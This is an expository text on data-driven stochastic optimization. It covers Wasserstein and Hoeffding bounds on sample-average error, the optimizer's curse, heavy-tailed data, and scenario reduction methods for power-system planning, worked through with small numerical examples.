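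The relevant m is the dimension of the set on which the probability lies, which can be much smaller than the length of the list. Calls for the van come from only two villages, so W1 between the true and estimated distributions is 10 kilometres times the absolute error in the share of calls from kilometre 0. With a true share of 0.3 and 100 recorded calls, W1 averages about 0.37 kilometres. If P is uniform on a two-dimensional surface in a ten-dimensional space, W1 shrinks at roughly the rate for two dimensions.

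Weed and Bach also show that the rate can change as N grows. Suppose all the probability lies in k small balls of radius Δ in a region of diameter 1. Up to about k/(2Δ)² observations, the average W1 is at most 12·√(k/N) in any dimension m. With four balls of radius 0.001, this holds up to a million observations, where the bound is 0.024. For the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional ball, W1 is still at least 0.11 after a million observations. In the four-ball case, only a larger sample would show how the probability is spread within each ball, and W1 would then fall at the slow rate.

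### Finitely many decisions

We can also bound the optimal risk directly from the losses, without using W1. For a fixed decision x, the estimated risk R(Q,x) is an average of N independent losses whose expected value is R(P,x). Its error shrinks like 1/√N whatever the dimension of ξ, because each loss is a single number.

Suppose the losses of x lie in an interval of length B. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error:

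probability that |R(Q,x) − R(P,x)| ≥ t is at most 2·exp(−2Nt²/B²).

To derive it, let Y be the loss minus its expected value. For every s > 0, the expected value of exp(sY) is at most exp(s²B²/8), a lemma that follows from the convexity of the exponential function. A positive quantity exceeds a level c with probability at most its expected value divided by c. Applied to the exponential of s times the sum of the N values of Y, this shows that the average is t or more too high with probability at most

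exp(N·s²B²/8 − s·N·t).

This is smallest at s = 4t/B², where it equals exp(−2Nt²/B²). The same argument applies when the average is too low, which accounts for the factor 2.

Now let there be K allowed decisions. The probability that at least one of the K estimates is wrong by t or more is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound. If the sum may be at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every estimate has an error of at most

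t = B·√(ln(2K/α)/(2N)).

With losses of range 100, 1,000 decisions, 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, t is 100·√(ln(40,000)/20,000), or about 2.3. This bounds the problem-based distance D, so the estimated optimal risk is off by at most 2.3 and the excess risk is at most 4.6. Quadrupling the number of observations halves both bounds. Having a million decisions instead of a thousand would raise t only to about 3.0. Neither m nor a Lipschitz constant appears in the formula, and the losses may be discontinuous.

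The bound based on W1 is much weaker for losses with the same range. Let ξ be uniform on the ten-dimensional ball of diameter 1, and let the losses have Lipschitz constant L = 100, so that no loss varies by more than 100. With 10,000 observations, L·W1 is at least 18, and reducing it to 2.3 would take at least about nine trillion observations.

Even 2.3 is usually pessimistic, because it allows for the largest error among the 1,000 decisions. Kleywegt and Shapiro show that if only one decision is best, the error in the optimal risk approaches a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√N as N grows, where σ is the standard deviation of that decision's loss. With σ = 20, the typical error after 10,000 observations is 0.2.

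Choosing the right decision can be easier still. The plug-in decision is wrong only if the estimated risk of some decision is off by at least half the gap between the best decision and the next best. Kleywegt and Shapiro prove that, under a condition on the tails of the losses, the probability of such an error falls exponentially with N. With 100 recorded calls, the repair firm parks its van at the wrong end of the road only if at least half of the calls came from kilometre 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is below 0.0004, so the average excess risk is below 0.002 kilometres, whereas the bound 2L·W1 averages about 0.73 kilometres.

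These advantages can disappear when the range B is large. An example from Kleywegt and Shapiro can be read as a choice about insurance, where a disaster has probability 1/(k + 1). Doing nothing costs 0. Selling insurance earns 1 in normal times and costs 2k in a disaster, while buying it costs 2 in normal times and pays k in a disaster. Selling and buying both have a risk of k/(k + 1), so doing nothing is best. But selling looks best in any sample without a disaster, and buying looks best in any sample of at most k/2 observations that includes one. For k = 1,000, a sample of 500 or fewer observations therefore never leads to the right choice.

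### Very many decisions

The method can handle very large sets of options because the number of observations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. *Optimizing Offer Sets in Sub-Linear Time* (2020) uses the same two steps for the problem of offering at most k out of n items. There are at most about k·n^k possible offers, so if values lie between 0 and 1, a number of observations proportional to k·log(n)/ε² keeps the average loss from acting on the sample below ε.

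When x varies continuously, the union bound cannot be applied to every decision. *Sample Complexity of Sample Average Approximation for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2019) covers the decision set with a fine net of points and applies the bound to those points. This requires the losses to be Lipschitz in x, a condition the risk bound does not need. The net has (C/ε)^d points, where C is a constant and d is the dimension of x. The logarithm of this number, and with it the N that the bound requires, grows only in proportion to d.

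For the newsvendor, who faces a single uncertain number, the net gives a looser bound than W1. With demand between 0 and 100, the losses range up to 300, and a net of 1,001 orders gives an error bound of about 7 at 10,000 observations. The W1 bound for the same sample averages at most 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The union bound over the net is looser because it ignores that neighbouring orders have almost the same error.

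In two-stage programs, the required sample size also depends on how much late corrections cost. Swamy and Shmoys prove that, for a large class of two-stage linear programs, it grows polynomially with the size of the problem, the inverse of the desired accuracy, and λ, the largest ratio of an item's later price to its price now. For the producer who makes units at 2 and can buy them later at 8, λ is 4.

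### The functions that W1 guards against

Estimating a distribution accurately in W1 takes so much data because W1 is the largest difference between the averages under P and Q over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. When Q is an empirical distribution, one of the worst of these functions is the distance from ξ to the nearest observation. Its average under Q is zero because it is zero at every observation, but its average under P is at least 0.18 in the ten-dimensional example. Such a function depends on the observations themselves, and hardly any practical problem has it as a loss.

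Suppose customers' tastes are points in ten dimensions, and a customer's loss is the distance to the closest product in the catalogue. A company that has seen 10,000 customers and may offer 10,000 products can match each of those customers exactly, so its estimated optimal risk is 0. The true optimal risk is at least 0.18, by the limit for any N points. If the company always adds one product per observation, the true optimal risk falls only like N^(−1/10), and so does the error in its estimate. If it offers only ten products, the error shrinks at about the square-root rate.

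Linear losses are the other extreme. For an investor with positions x of length at most 1 and losses −x·ξ, D is again the size of the error in the mean. In the ball of diameter 1, that error averages at most 0.5/√N, or 0.005 for 10,000 observations, while W1 is at least 0.18.

### Losses that depend on one combination

Often a loss depends on a long list ξ only through one linear combination. Suppose a central warehouse supplies ten shops, each with demand between 0 and 10, and has the newsvendor's costs of 1 for each unit left over and 3 for each unit short. The loss depends only on total demand S. Its expected value depends only on the distribution of S, so the risk bound holds with the one-dimensional distance:

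|v(P) − v(Q)| ≤ 3·W1(distribution of S under P, distribution of S under Q).

Under Q, S has the empirical distribution of the N recorded totals. Totals lie between 0 and 100, so with 10,000 observations W1 averages at most 0.5 and the bound at most 1.5. If the analyst instead treats the ten demands as a point in ten dimensions, the Lipschitz constant becomes 3√10, or about 9.5. If the shops' demands are independent and uniform, W1 is then at least 3.3 and the bound is at least 31.

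The combination here is the same for every decision. In a portfolio problem where the loss has a kink, each portfolio has its own combination, and the one-dimensional bound still holds for each portfolio separately. A bound that holds for all portfolios at once is larger by a factor of about √m, apart from logarithms, but keeps the square-root rate in N.

Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples*, study another optimal risk with a single uncertain number, a random loss Z. The risk is the lowest value of t + E[u(Z − t)] over all numbers t, where u is an increasing convex function. If u has Lipschitz constant K, and (E|Z|^q)^(1/q) ≤ T for some q above 2, they show that the average error of the estimate from N observations is at most 39·K·T/√N. The 1/√N rate is good, but the constant is large. For the average of the worst 5% of losses,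 a common measure in finance, K is 20, so the bound is below T only with more than about 600,000 observations.

### The optimizer's curse

The bounds limit the size of the error in the optimal risk. For a sample average, the direction of the error on average is also certain: v(Q) is too low. Kleywegt and Shapiro give a short proof. For every allowed decision x,

v(Q) ≤ R(Q,x),

because v(Q) is the lowest estimated risk of all. Now average both sides over all the records that chance could have produced. The average of R(Q,x) is R(P,x), so the average of v(Q) is at most R(P,x). This holds for every x, including the truly best one, and therefore

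average of v(Q) ≤ v(P).

Since the excess risk is never negative, on average the forecast is too good and the result is too bad. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this effect its name in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They explain that choosing the option with the best estimate favours options whose estimates are too optimistic.

A larger sample reduces the bias. The average loss over N + 1 observations equals the mean of the N + 1 averages that each leave out one observation. The minimum of a mean of functions is at least the mean of their minima, so the expected value of v(Q) rises or stays the same as the sample grows.

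The curse is worst when several decisions are almost equally good. Suppose the true probability of a call for the van is 0.5 at each end of the road. Every parking spot then has a risk of 5 kilometres, but a firm with 100 recorded calls picks the end that happened to have more of them, and its estimate of the risk averages 4.6 kilometres. If the true share from one end is 0.3, the firm almost always picks the better end, and the bias nearly vanishes.

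Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the paper's figures for the average disappointment, which a programming error had made too small. The average is 0.85 when the three options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are 1 apart (the original paper had 0.22), and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

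When decisions vary continuously and the risk is smoothly curved, the bias is of order 1/N. It can be computed exactly for the investor with the loss −xξ + κx²/2. If the return has mean μ and variance σ², the estimated optimal risk is on average σ²/(2κN) below the true optimal risk, and the true risk of the chosen position is on average the same amount above it. With a mean of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1, κ = 0.1 and 100 observations, the best position has a risk of −0.0005, a gain of 0.0005. On average, the investor expects a gain of 0.001 but actually gains nothing.

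The biases add up when there are many assets. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, tested a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The average loss over those observations was too optimistic. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses a portfolio from four-fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, was too pessimistic because it chose each portfolio from fewer observations. Their method uses a formula to estimate the bias of order 1/N and subtracts it. The result was close enough to the true expected loss to identify the best setting of the portfolio model.

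If new observations are easy to obtain, the analyst can use the bias to estimate an upper bound on a decision's excess risk. Kleywegt and Shapiro solve the sample problem several times with independent samples and average the optimal values, which gives an estimate of the minimum risk that is too low on average. They then evaluate one chosen decision on a new, larger sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of its risk. The second estimate minus the first is, on average, at least the decision's excess risk, so the analyst can stop sampling when the difference is small enough.

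A fresh sample removes the bias only if we can use it to compute the loss each decision would have produced. The newsvendor can compute the loss of any order once demand is known, but a hospital that gave a patient one treatment never sees the result of another. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies for problems of this second kind. All but two filled in the missing outcomes with a predictive model. The proof of the curse replaces the average of R(Q,x) by R(P,x), and this step fails when the model is systematically wrong about some decisions. The optimization then tends to choose decisions that the model's errors make look better than they are. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities under conditions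 where no policy could beat random assignment, and the standard evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for this problem range from 22% to 75%. Training one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it does not help if both models have the same bias.

### Fitting a model to the sample

An analyst who knows the form of P can estimate it with a much smaller W1 error than the empirical distribution gives. Suppose ξ consists of ten independent normal quantities with known variances of 1 and unknown means, and Q is the same distribution with the sample means in place of the true ones. Q is then P shifted by the error in the means, and W1 is the length of that shift, about 0.03 on average for 10,000 observations. For the empirical distribution, the average W1 is about 1.5 or more, according to a limit formula that Fournier quotes.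 In general, if W1 between two members of the family is at most a constant times the difference between their parameters, the W1 error of the fitted distribution shrinks at the same square-root rate as the error in the estimated parameters.

If the assumed family is wrong, some error remains however much data there is. Suppose the newsvendor's demand is uniform between 0 and 100, but the seller fits a normal distribution. With unlimited data the fitted mean is 50 and the standard deviation 28.9, so the seller orders 69.5 instead of the optimal 75, which gives an excess risk of 0.61. Ordering the 75% quantile of the N recorded demands has an average excess risk of about 37.5/N. The normal model still does better in small samples, since a mean and a standard deviation are easier to estimate than a quantile, but the quantile of the recorded demands does better beyond roughly 30 observations.

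Iyengar and colleagues call this procedure estimate-then-optimize. They contrast it with choosing the parameters that lead to the decision with the lowest average loss over the record. The second procedure fixes the problem in this example. Every possible order is optimal for some normal distribution, so the seller ends up with the order that is best for the record.

Between a fixed family and no assumption at all lies the assumption that P has a smooth density. The empirical distribution cannot exploit it. Divol (2021), in *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure*, considers densities that stay between two positive limits, and the distance is still of order N^(−1/m). The gain comes from spreading each observation over a neighbourhood of width h. If the density has s derivatives, a suitable way of spreading distorts the distribution by a W1 distance of order h^(s+1).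 In return, the corrections on scales finer than h, which dominate the cost when m is 3 or more, are no longer necessary, and the remaining ones cost about h^(1 − m/2)/√N. Balancing the two errors gives a W1 of order

N^(−(1+s)/(m+2s)).

With s = 0, this is the earlier rate. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data with no derivatives, 64 times as much with one, and about 10 times as much with five. The constants can be large, however, and smoothing helps little for a fixed decision, because the error in its average loss over the raw data already shrinks at the square-root rate.

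### Heavy tails

All these rates assume that extreme values are rare enough. Fournier and Guillin measure this by the largest order q for which the average of ‖ξ‖^q is finite. Their bound on the average W1 contains a second term,

N^(−(q−1)/q),

which does not depend on the dimension. In one dimension it dominates when q is below 2. With q = 1.5 it is N^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times the data. With q = 1.1 it takes 2,048 times. In ten dimensions the first term is already so slow that the tails matter only when q is below 10/9.

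They show with an example that the term cannot be removed. Suppose the density falls off like ‖ξ‖^(−q−m). The true distribution then places probability of about 1/N beyond a distance of 2N^(1/q) from the origin, yet the chance that no observation lies beyond N^(1/q) does not shrink as N grows. When no observation does, any transport plan must move this probability of 1/N at least N^(1/q), so the distance between the true and empirical distributions is at least about N^(1/q)/N.

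When demand has a heavy tail, the slow rate also affects the optimal risk. Suppose the newsvendor's demand exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5) for every t above 1. Every order leaves the seller exposed to huge shortages, so the average loss over a record of N demands is sensitive to extreme values, as the average demand is. In most records, which contain no extreme demand, the average loss is below the true risk, while in the few that contain one it is far above. The typical error shrinks like N^(−1/3). Hoeffding's inequality does not apply because the losses are unbounded.

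The best order is easy to learn. It is the 75% quantile, about 2.52, which again does not depend on how large the extreme demands are. Ordering the 75% quantile of the record has an average excess risk of about 2.5/N. With 10,000 observations, the seller orders almost exactly the right quantity but still has only a rough estimate of what it will cost.

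## Replacing many electricity-demand scenarios by a few

A large sample gives an accurate estimate of the distribution, but the program built on it may be too big to solve, because each scenario adds its own copy of the correction variables and constraints. Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003), in *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, describe a weekly production plan for 25 thermal and 7 pumped-storage power plants. Even with a single demand scenario, the model has 4,200 yes-or-no variables, 6,652 continuous variables and 13,441 constraints.

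Scenario reduction replaces the large set of scenarios with a few, which are given new probabilities, before the program is solved. The analyst knows both distributions, so they can compute W1 instead of estimating it. In this section, P is the distribution on the large set and Q is the distribution on the reduced one. If P itself comes from a sample, the distance from the unknown true distribution to Q is at most the sampling error (the distance from the true distribution to P) plus the reduction error (the distance from P to Q).

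### Where the deleted probability goes

Let P have scenarios ξ₁, …, ξ_N with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and suppose the analyst has already decided which of them to keep. The remaining question is how to set the new probabilities. Dupačová and her co-authors prove that W1 is smallest when each deleted scenario gives its whole probability to the nearest kept one. The distance is then

W1(P,Q) = Σ pᵢ · min ‖ξᵢ − ξⱼ‖,

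where the sum runs over the deleted scenarios i and the minimum over the kept scenarios j.

Whatever the new probabilities are, a transport plan must move the probability pᵢ of each deleted scenario to kept scenarios, which adds at least pᵢ times the distance to the nearest one to the transport cost. The total is therefore at least the sum above. The nearest-scenario rule achieves this sum because the probability of each kept scenario stays in place and adds nothing. The proof works for any non-negative transport cost that is zero from a scenario to itself, even if the cost is not symmetric or violates the triangle inequality.

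As an example, suppose a small utility buys power a day ahead at the newsvendor's costs, 3 for each unit short and 1 for each unit left over. Demand is 10, 12, 30 or 50, each with probability 1/4, and the utility may keep two scenarios. The best pair is 12 and 50. The demand of 10 moves 2 units and the demand of 30 moves 18 units, both to 12, so

W1 = (2 + 18)/4 = 5,

and the new probabilities are 3/4 for 12 and 1/4 for 50. Three other pairs give 5.5, keeping 30 and 50 gives 9.5, and keeping 10 and 12 gives 14.

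In the full set, demand is at most 30 with probability 0.75, so every purchase from 30 to 50 is best, with a risk of 24.5. In the reduced set, demand is at most 12 with probability 0.75, so every purchase from 12 to 50 is best, with a risk of 28.5. The optimal risk changes by 4, within the risk bound of 3 × 5 = 15. But a utility that buys 12 units has a true risk of 42.5 and an excess risk of 18, close to the newsvendor's bound of 4·W1 = 20. The excess risk remains large without ties. If a missing unit costs 2.9 instead of 3, the only best purchase is 12 for the reduced set and 30 for the full set, and the excess risk is 17.1.

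### Choosing which scenarios to keep

With four scenarios, the utility can try all six pairs, but there are about 10²² ways to keep 10 scenarios out of 729. Finding the best choice is the k-median problem, which also arises when a firm places k warehouses as close as possible to its customers. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Heitsch and Römisch (2007), in *A note on scenario reduction for two-stage stochastic programs*, point to fast algorithms whose result is never more than about six times the optimum. Analysts mostly use two simpler methods that lack such a guarantee.

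Backward reduction deletes scenarios one at a time. Each step deletes the scenario with the smallest product of probability and distance to the nearest remaining scenario. In the example, the first step is a tie, because this product is 0.5 for both 10 and 12. If the method deletes 10, it next deletes 30, whose product is 4.5, and finds the best pair. If it deletes 12 first, it ends with a distance of 5.5.

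Forward selection starts with no scenarios and at each step adds the one that gives the smallest distance. The first choice is again a tie, since keeping only 12 or only 30 gives a distance of 14.5. After 12 the method adds 50 and finds the best pair, but after 30 it adds 10 or 12 and again ends at a distance of 5.5.

Dupačová and colleagues also give a lower bound that shows how far a greedy method's result may be from the best one. The probability of each deleted scenario must move at least as far as that scenario's nearest neighbour in the full set. No choice of deletions can therefore have a smaller total than the sum of the smallest products of probability and nearest-neighbour distance, one for each deletion. For two deletions in the example, the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, far below the true minimum of 5, because 10 and 12 are each other's nearest neighbours and neither can move to the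 other if both are deleted. The bound is exact when every deleted scenario's nearest neighbour stays in the set. A second version of backward reduction uses this fact to delete whole groups of scenarios in one step.

### Placing the scenarios freely

In optimal quantization, the analyst can place the n new scenarios anywhere in the space, not only at points in the old set, and chooses them to minimize the average distance from ξ to the nearest one. The nearest-point rule still gives the best probabilities. Finding the points is harder because, as Pflug and Pichler note, the average distance is not convex in the positions of the points.

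Placing representatives anywhere, rather than only at original scenarios, gains little when P has finitely many of them. For a single uncertain number, the best representative of a group under W1 is its median, which can always be one of its members. In more dimensions, restricting representatives to the original scenarios can at most double W1. Suppose we replace each freely placed representative with the closest scenario in its group. Every other scenario in the group is at least as far from the old representative, so by the triangle inequality its distance to the new one is at most twice its old distance.

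For a continuous distribution, quantization shows how many scenarios are needed. If demand is uniform between 0 and 100, the best n points are the midpoints of n equal intervals. The average distance to a midpoint is a quarter of the interval's length, so W1 = 25/n. Ten points give 2.5, which is about the average W1 of a random sample of 160. With these ten points, 5, 15, …, 95, the utility buys 75 units, the optimal amount, and calculates a risk of 37, while the true risk is 37.5.

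If the density f of demand varies, the points should not simply follow it. Place n·λ(t) points per unit of length around t, where λ integrates to 1. The average distance there is about 1/(4n·λ(t)), and W1 is about the integral of f/(4nλ). This is smallest when λ is proportional to the square root of f, which gives

W1 ≈ (∫ √f(t) dt)²/(4n).

Where demand is four times as likely, the points are only twice as dense, because the rare regions would otherwise lie too far from any point. Zador's theorem, which Pflug and Pichler use, extends this to m dimensions. There W1 shrinks at the rate n^(−1/m), with a constant determined by the probability density. For m ≥ 3, a random sample achieves the same rate, so careful placement improves only the constant.

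### The power-load experiment

Dupačová and colleagues tested their methods on the load of the hydro-thermal power system. They fitted a time-series model to one year of hourly load, simulated many possible weeks with it, and built the scenarios from the simulations' means and standard deviations. They treated the first day's load as known. On each of the six following days, the load could take a low, medium or high course, which gives 3⁶ = 729 equally likely scenarios. Each scenario is a list of 168 hourly values, and the distance between two scenarios is the Euclidean distance between their lists.

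| Scenarios kept | W1, forward selection | W1, backward reduction in groups | Time, forward | Time, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 8,149 s | 8 s |
| 400 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 6,146 s | 8 s |
| 300 | 11.9% | 13.2% | 4,280 s | 8 s |
| 50 | 31.8% | 32.6% | 212 s | 8 s |
| 10 | 48.1% | 50.1% | 19 s | 8 s |
| 2 | 81.9% | 76.2% | 9 s | 8 s |

The percentages are shares of the smallest W1 that any single scenario can achieve. Forward selection was usually slightly more accurate than backward reduction, but far slower when many scenarios were kept. When only two were kept, backward reduction was more accurate.

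According to the paper's summary of these results, half the scenarios still give about 90% relative accuracy, and fewer than 2% of the scenarios give about 50%. Relative accuracy here is 100% minus the percentage in the table. It compares the reduced set with the best single scenario, whose accuracy is zero by definition. It does not measure the error in production costs or the quality of the plan, and the experiment reports only distances and computing times.

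The two kinds of accuracy can rank the same pairs of scenarios in opposite orders. In the utility's example, the best single scenario has W1 = 14.5, so keeping 12 and 50 gives a relative accuracy of 66%, and keeping 30 and 50 gives 34%. But the first pair can lead to an excess risk of 18, while the second always leads to zero excess risk, because its best purchases are those from 30 to 50, as in the full set.

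The risk bound can roughly convert the distances into costs. Suppose the plan is a two-stage program and a price π̄ caps the value of electricity in every hour. Since 144 hours are uncertain, the Lipschitz constant for the Euclidean distance is √144·π̄ = 12π̄. With ten scenarios W1 was 951, so the optimal risk changes by at most about 11,400π̄. The hourly load was around 6,000, or about a million for the week, so the bound is about 1% of the week's electricity valued at the price cap. But the cap is usually a penalty for unserved demand, and if it is fifty times the normal cost of a unit, the bound is more than half the weekly bill.

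Heitsch and Römisch later repeated the experiment with forward selection on a newer computer, and the W1 version took less than 10 seconds. They also used Fortet–Mourier distances of higher order, for which the nearest-scenario rule still holds if a movement may include stops at other scenarios. The higher the order, the more the method tended to keep scenarios near the edge of the set.

*The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction* (Ziel, 2020) reports that most work on scenario reduction uses Wasserstein-type distances, mainly because the 2003 method is fast and available as a ready-made function in the modelling software GAMS. Scenario reduction is also used outside electricity. For a gas network with hundreds of delivery points, Römisch's group reduced 1,000 simulated demand scenarios to 50 (*Scenario Reduction*, 2014).

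### What W1 leaves out

W1 compares the scenarios without regard to the decision. Ziel objects that the nearest-scenario rule can also distort the statistics of demand. He reduces four equally likely paths, three rising over time and one falling, to two. The rule keeps the most central rising path and gives it a probability of 75%. But this path peaks at odd hours, while the other three peak at even hours, so the average load of the reduced set peaks at the wrong times.

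Ziel proposes the energy distance instead. It is the average distance between a draw from P and a draw from Q, minus half the average distance between two draws from P and half that between two draws from Q, all independent. For a single number it equals

∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt,

where F and G are again the two cumulative distribution functions. Because of the square, two moderate gaps between F and G count for less than one large gap with the same total area. The energy distance no longer gives a deleted scenario's whole probability to one neighbour. In the utility's example, it keeps 12 and 50 but gives them probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37.

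Another remedy is to use the problem-based distance D, the largest error in risk over all allowed decisions. Römisch says that minimizing D over sets of scenarios is often extremely difficult, while using W1 instead brings back the slow rate n^(−1/m). If the losses are smooth enough, D shrinks almost like 1/n for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo points, which are random but evenly spread. René Henrion and Römisch later developed scenario reduction methods based on D.

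For the utility, minimizing D also keeps 12 and 50, with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31:

| What the method minimizes | Probabilities of 12 and 50 | W1 | D | Predicted optimal risk (true value 24.5) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 28.5 | 0 to 18 |
| D | 0.69 and 0.31 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Energy distance | 0.63 and 0.37 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| One-sided regret | 0.50 and 0.50 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 0 |

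The last row shows a method described below. In the last three rows, the probability of 12 is less than 0.75, so the best purchase is 50, which is also best for the full set. The example favours these methods because the W1 solution happens to lie exactly at the point where the best purchase changes.

### Measuring scenarios by regret

Dimitris Bertsimas and Nishanth Mundru proposed in 2023 to replace the distance between two scenarios by the cost of confusing them. Let x*(ξ) be the best decision for someone who knows that ξ will occur. The regret of preparing for ξ′ when ξ occurs is

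ℓ(x*(ξ′),ξ) − ℓ(x*(ξ),ξ).

Their transport cost is the average of this regret and the regret of the opposite mistake, sometimes plus a small multiple of the ordinary distance.

For the utility, buying 12 when demand is 30 costs 3 × 18 = 54, and buying 30 when demand is 12 costs 18. The average is 36, twice the difference between the two demands. The same holds for every pair of demands, so the new transport cost is 2·W1, and the method chooses the same scenarios and probabilities as it does with W1.

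Werner, Morales and colleagues (2026) drop the averaging in *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs*. They count only the regret of preparing for the kept scenario when the deleted one occurs, because this is the mistake the reduction can cause. Moving the demand of 30 to 12 then costs 54, while moving it to 50 costs only 20, so it goes to 50. The kept scenarios are still 12 and 50, now with equal probabilities, and the utility buys the right amount. But the prediction of the optimal risk is worse, 19 instead of 24.5.

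If only one scenario is kept, the one-sided cost provably finds the best one. The average regret of preparing for scenario j is the true risk of x*(ξⱼ) minus the average loss of someone who always knows ξ in advance. The second term is the same for every j, so minimizing the average regret also minimizes the true risk among the decisions that are best for a single scenario. In the example, the method keeps 30 or 50, both with zero excess risk, whereas 30 and 12 tie under W1.

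Werner and colleagues compared the methods on a problem in which a power company decides which plants to run before it knows how much wind power there will be. They measured each method's error as its excess risk, as a percentage of the optimal risk. On a small network with 200 scenarios, the one-sided cost had an average error of about 11% with one scenario and 2% with five. On a network with 170 generating units and 1,000 scenarios, the errors with one scenario and five were 2.4% and 0.4%. Other methods, including the one based on squared distances between scenarios, often needed 25 scenarios or more to do as well. But on the large network the solver stopped when it was within 1% of the optimum, so the comparison cannot resolve differences as small as 0.4%.

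Computing the regrets for 1,000 scenarios requires solving 1,000 planning problems with yes-or-no variables and 999,000 linear programs, which took about 45 minutes on 192 processor cores. An older measure of how much two scenarios differ, which Morales and three co-authors proposed in 2009, needs one planning problem and 1,000 linear programs, and took under a minute. It takes the decision that is best for the average scenario and treats two scenarios as similar if this decision costs about the same in both. It can therefore treat very different scenarios as identical. For example, if the utility plans for the average demand of 25.5, it loses 13.5 from surplus when demand is 12 and 13.5 from shortage when demand is 30, so the measure doesn't distinguish these two demands. On the small power network, the older measure was still more accurate than the averaged regret of Bertsimas and Mundru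 whenever it kept more than one scenario.

Werner and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. They first use the older cost to reduce the 1,000 scenarios to 50, then use the one-sided regret to choose among these. This took about two and a half minutes and was practically as accurate as applying the one-sided regret to all 1,000.

### When a regret-based cost gives a guarantee

The optimality proof for one scenario does not extend to two. Suppose a power company decides whether to run a reserve plant, and three situations are equally likely:

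| Loss | No shortage | Mild shortage | Severe shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the plant | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it off | 0 | 1 | 100 |

Running the plant is best in both shortages, so confusing one with the other causes no regret. A regret-based method may therefore delete the severe shortage and give its probability to the mild one at a transport cost of zero. In the reduced problem, running the plant has a risk of 3.3 and leaving it off a risk of 0.7, so the company leaves it off. The true risk of leaving it off is 33.7, compared with 3.3 for running it. The regrets do not measure how much is at stake in each scenario, which matters whenever one decision must compromise between several scenarios.

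The theorem of Peyrouset and Tran that corrected the W1 bound for two-stage programs rests on a condition that rules out this failure. Define the worst increase in loss between two scenarios as

r(ξ,ξ′) = sup { ℓ(x,ξ) − ℓ(x,ξ′) } over all x in X.

A transport cost c satisfies regret domination if r(ξ,ξ′) ≤ β·c(ξ,ξ′) for some constant β and all pairs of scenarios. If c is symmetric, the theorem gives

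|v(P) − v(Q)| ≤ β·T(P,Q),

where T(P,Q) is the least average of c(ξ,ξ′) over all couplings of P and Q.

The proof applies the coupling argument for W1 to the plug-in decision x̂. Since v(P) ≤ R(P,x̂) and v(Q) = R(Q,x̂), any coupling of ξ and ξ′ gives

v(P) − v(Q) ≤ E[ℓ(x̂,ξ) − ℓ(x̂,ξ′)] ≤ E[r(ξ,ξ′)] ≤ β·E[c(ξ,ξ′)].

For an optimal coupling, the right-hand side is β·T(P,Q). Exchanging P and Q gives the bound in the other direction. If c is not symmetric, T(P,Q) and T(Q,P) can differ, and β times the larger one bounds the error.

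The condition fails in the reserve-plant example because leaving the plant off costs 99 more in a severe shortage than in a mild one, so r is 99 while c is zero, and no β is large enough. The theorem correctly takes the supremum over all decisions, which is essential. The introduction of the paper states a weaker condition, which compares only the decisions that are best for one of the two scenarios. The averaged regret satisfies that weaker condition with β = 2, but the optimal risks are 3.3 and 0.7 even though the transport cost is zero.

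In 2003, Dupačová and colleagues derived a bound of the same form as Peyrouset and Tran's for convex programs, with symmetric, continuous costs that need not satisfy the triangle inequality. Peyrouset and Tran's theorem removes the assumptions of convexity and continuity and allows asymmetric costs. They overstate the gap in earlier work when they present their result as necessary because classical theory requires c to be a distance, which regret-based costs generally are not.

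Applied to the cost of Bertsimas and Mundru, the theorem provides a guarantee only through the added multiple of the ordinary distance, α‖ξ − ξ′‖. Peyrouset and Tran obtain β = L/α, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the losses. Then

β·c(ξ,ξ′) = L·‖ξ − ξ′‖ + (L/α)·regret,

so the resulting bound is never smaller than L·W1. The method may choose better scenarios than W1, but this theorem cannot show it.

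The formula also assumes that the regret is never negative, which holds only if the regret includes the cost of the first decision. Peyrouset and Tran leave that cost out. Suppose a producer can make units today at 2 each, or buy up to 20 units tomorrow at 1 each and any more at 8. If demand is 20, the best plan is to make nothing and buy 20. If demand is 50, the best plan is to make 30 and buy 20. If the producer makes 30 and demand turns out to be 20, it buys nothing tomorrow and saves 20, so the regret is −20 without the 60 spent today and 40 with it.

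The theorem can give a smaller bound than L·W1 if c(ξ,ξ′) is the larger of r(ξ,ξ′) and r(ξ′,ξ), and if the analyst can narrow down the decisions. For example, suppose the utility knows that it should buy between 30 and 50 units. Demands of 10, 12 and 30 then lead to a surplus or an exact match, so moving probability among them changes the loss by 1 per unit instead of up to 3. Keeping only 12 and 50 now has a transport cost of (2 + 18)/4 = 5, and β is 1. The bound on the change in optimal risk falls from 15 to 5, and the actual change is 4.

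## Whole-unit decisions and probability limits, where the loss jumps

The risk bound and its variants for two-stage programs all require a loss without jumps. Suppose the loss is 1 when ξ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. If ξ is certain to be 0 under the estimate and ε > 0 under the truth, W1 is ε, but the risk rises from 0 to 1. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no constant L makes L·W1 a valid bound.

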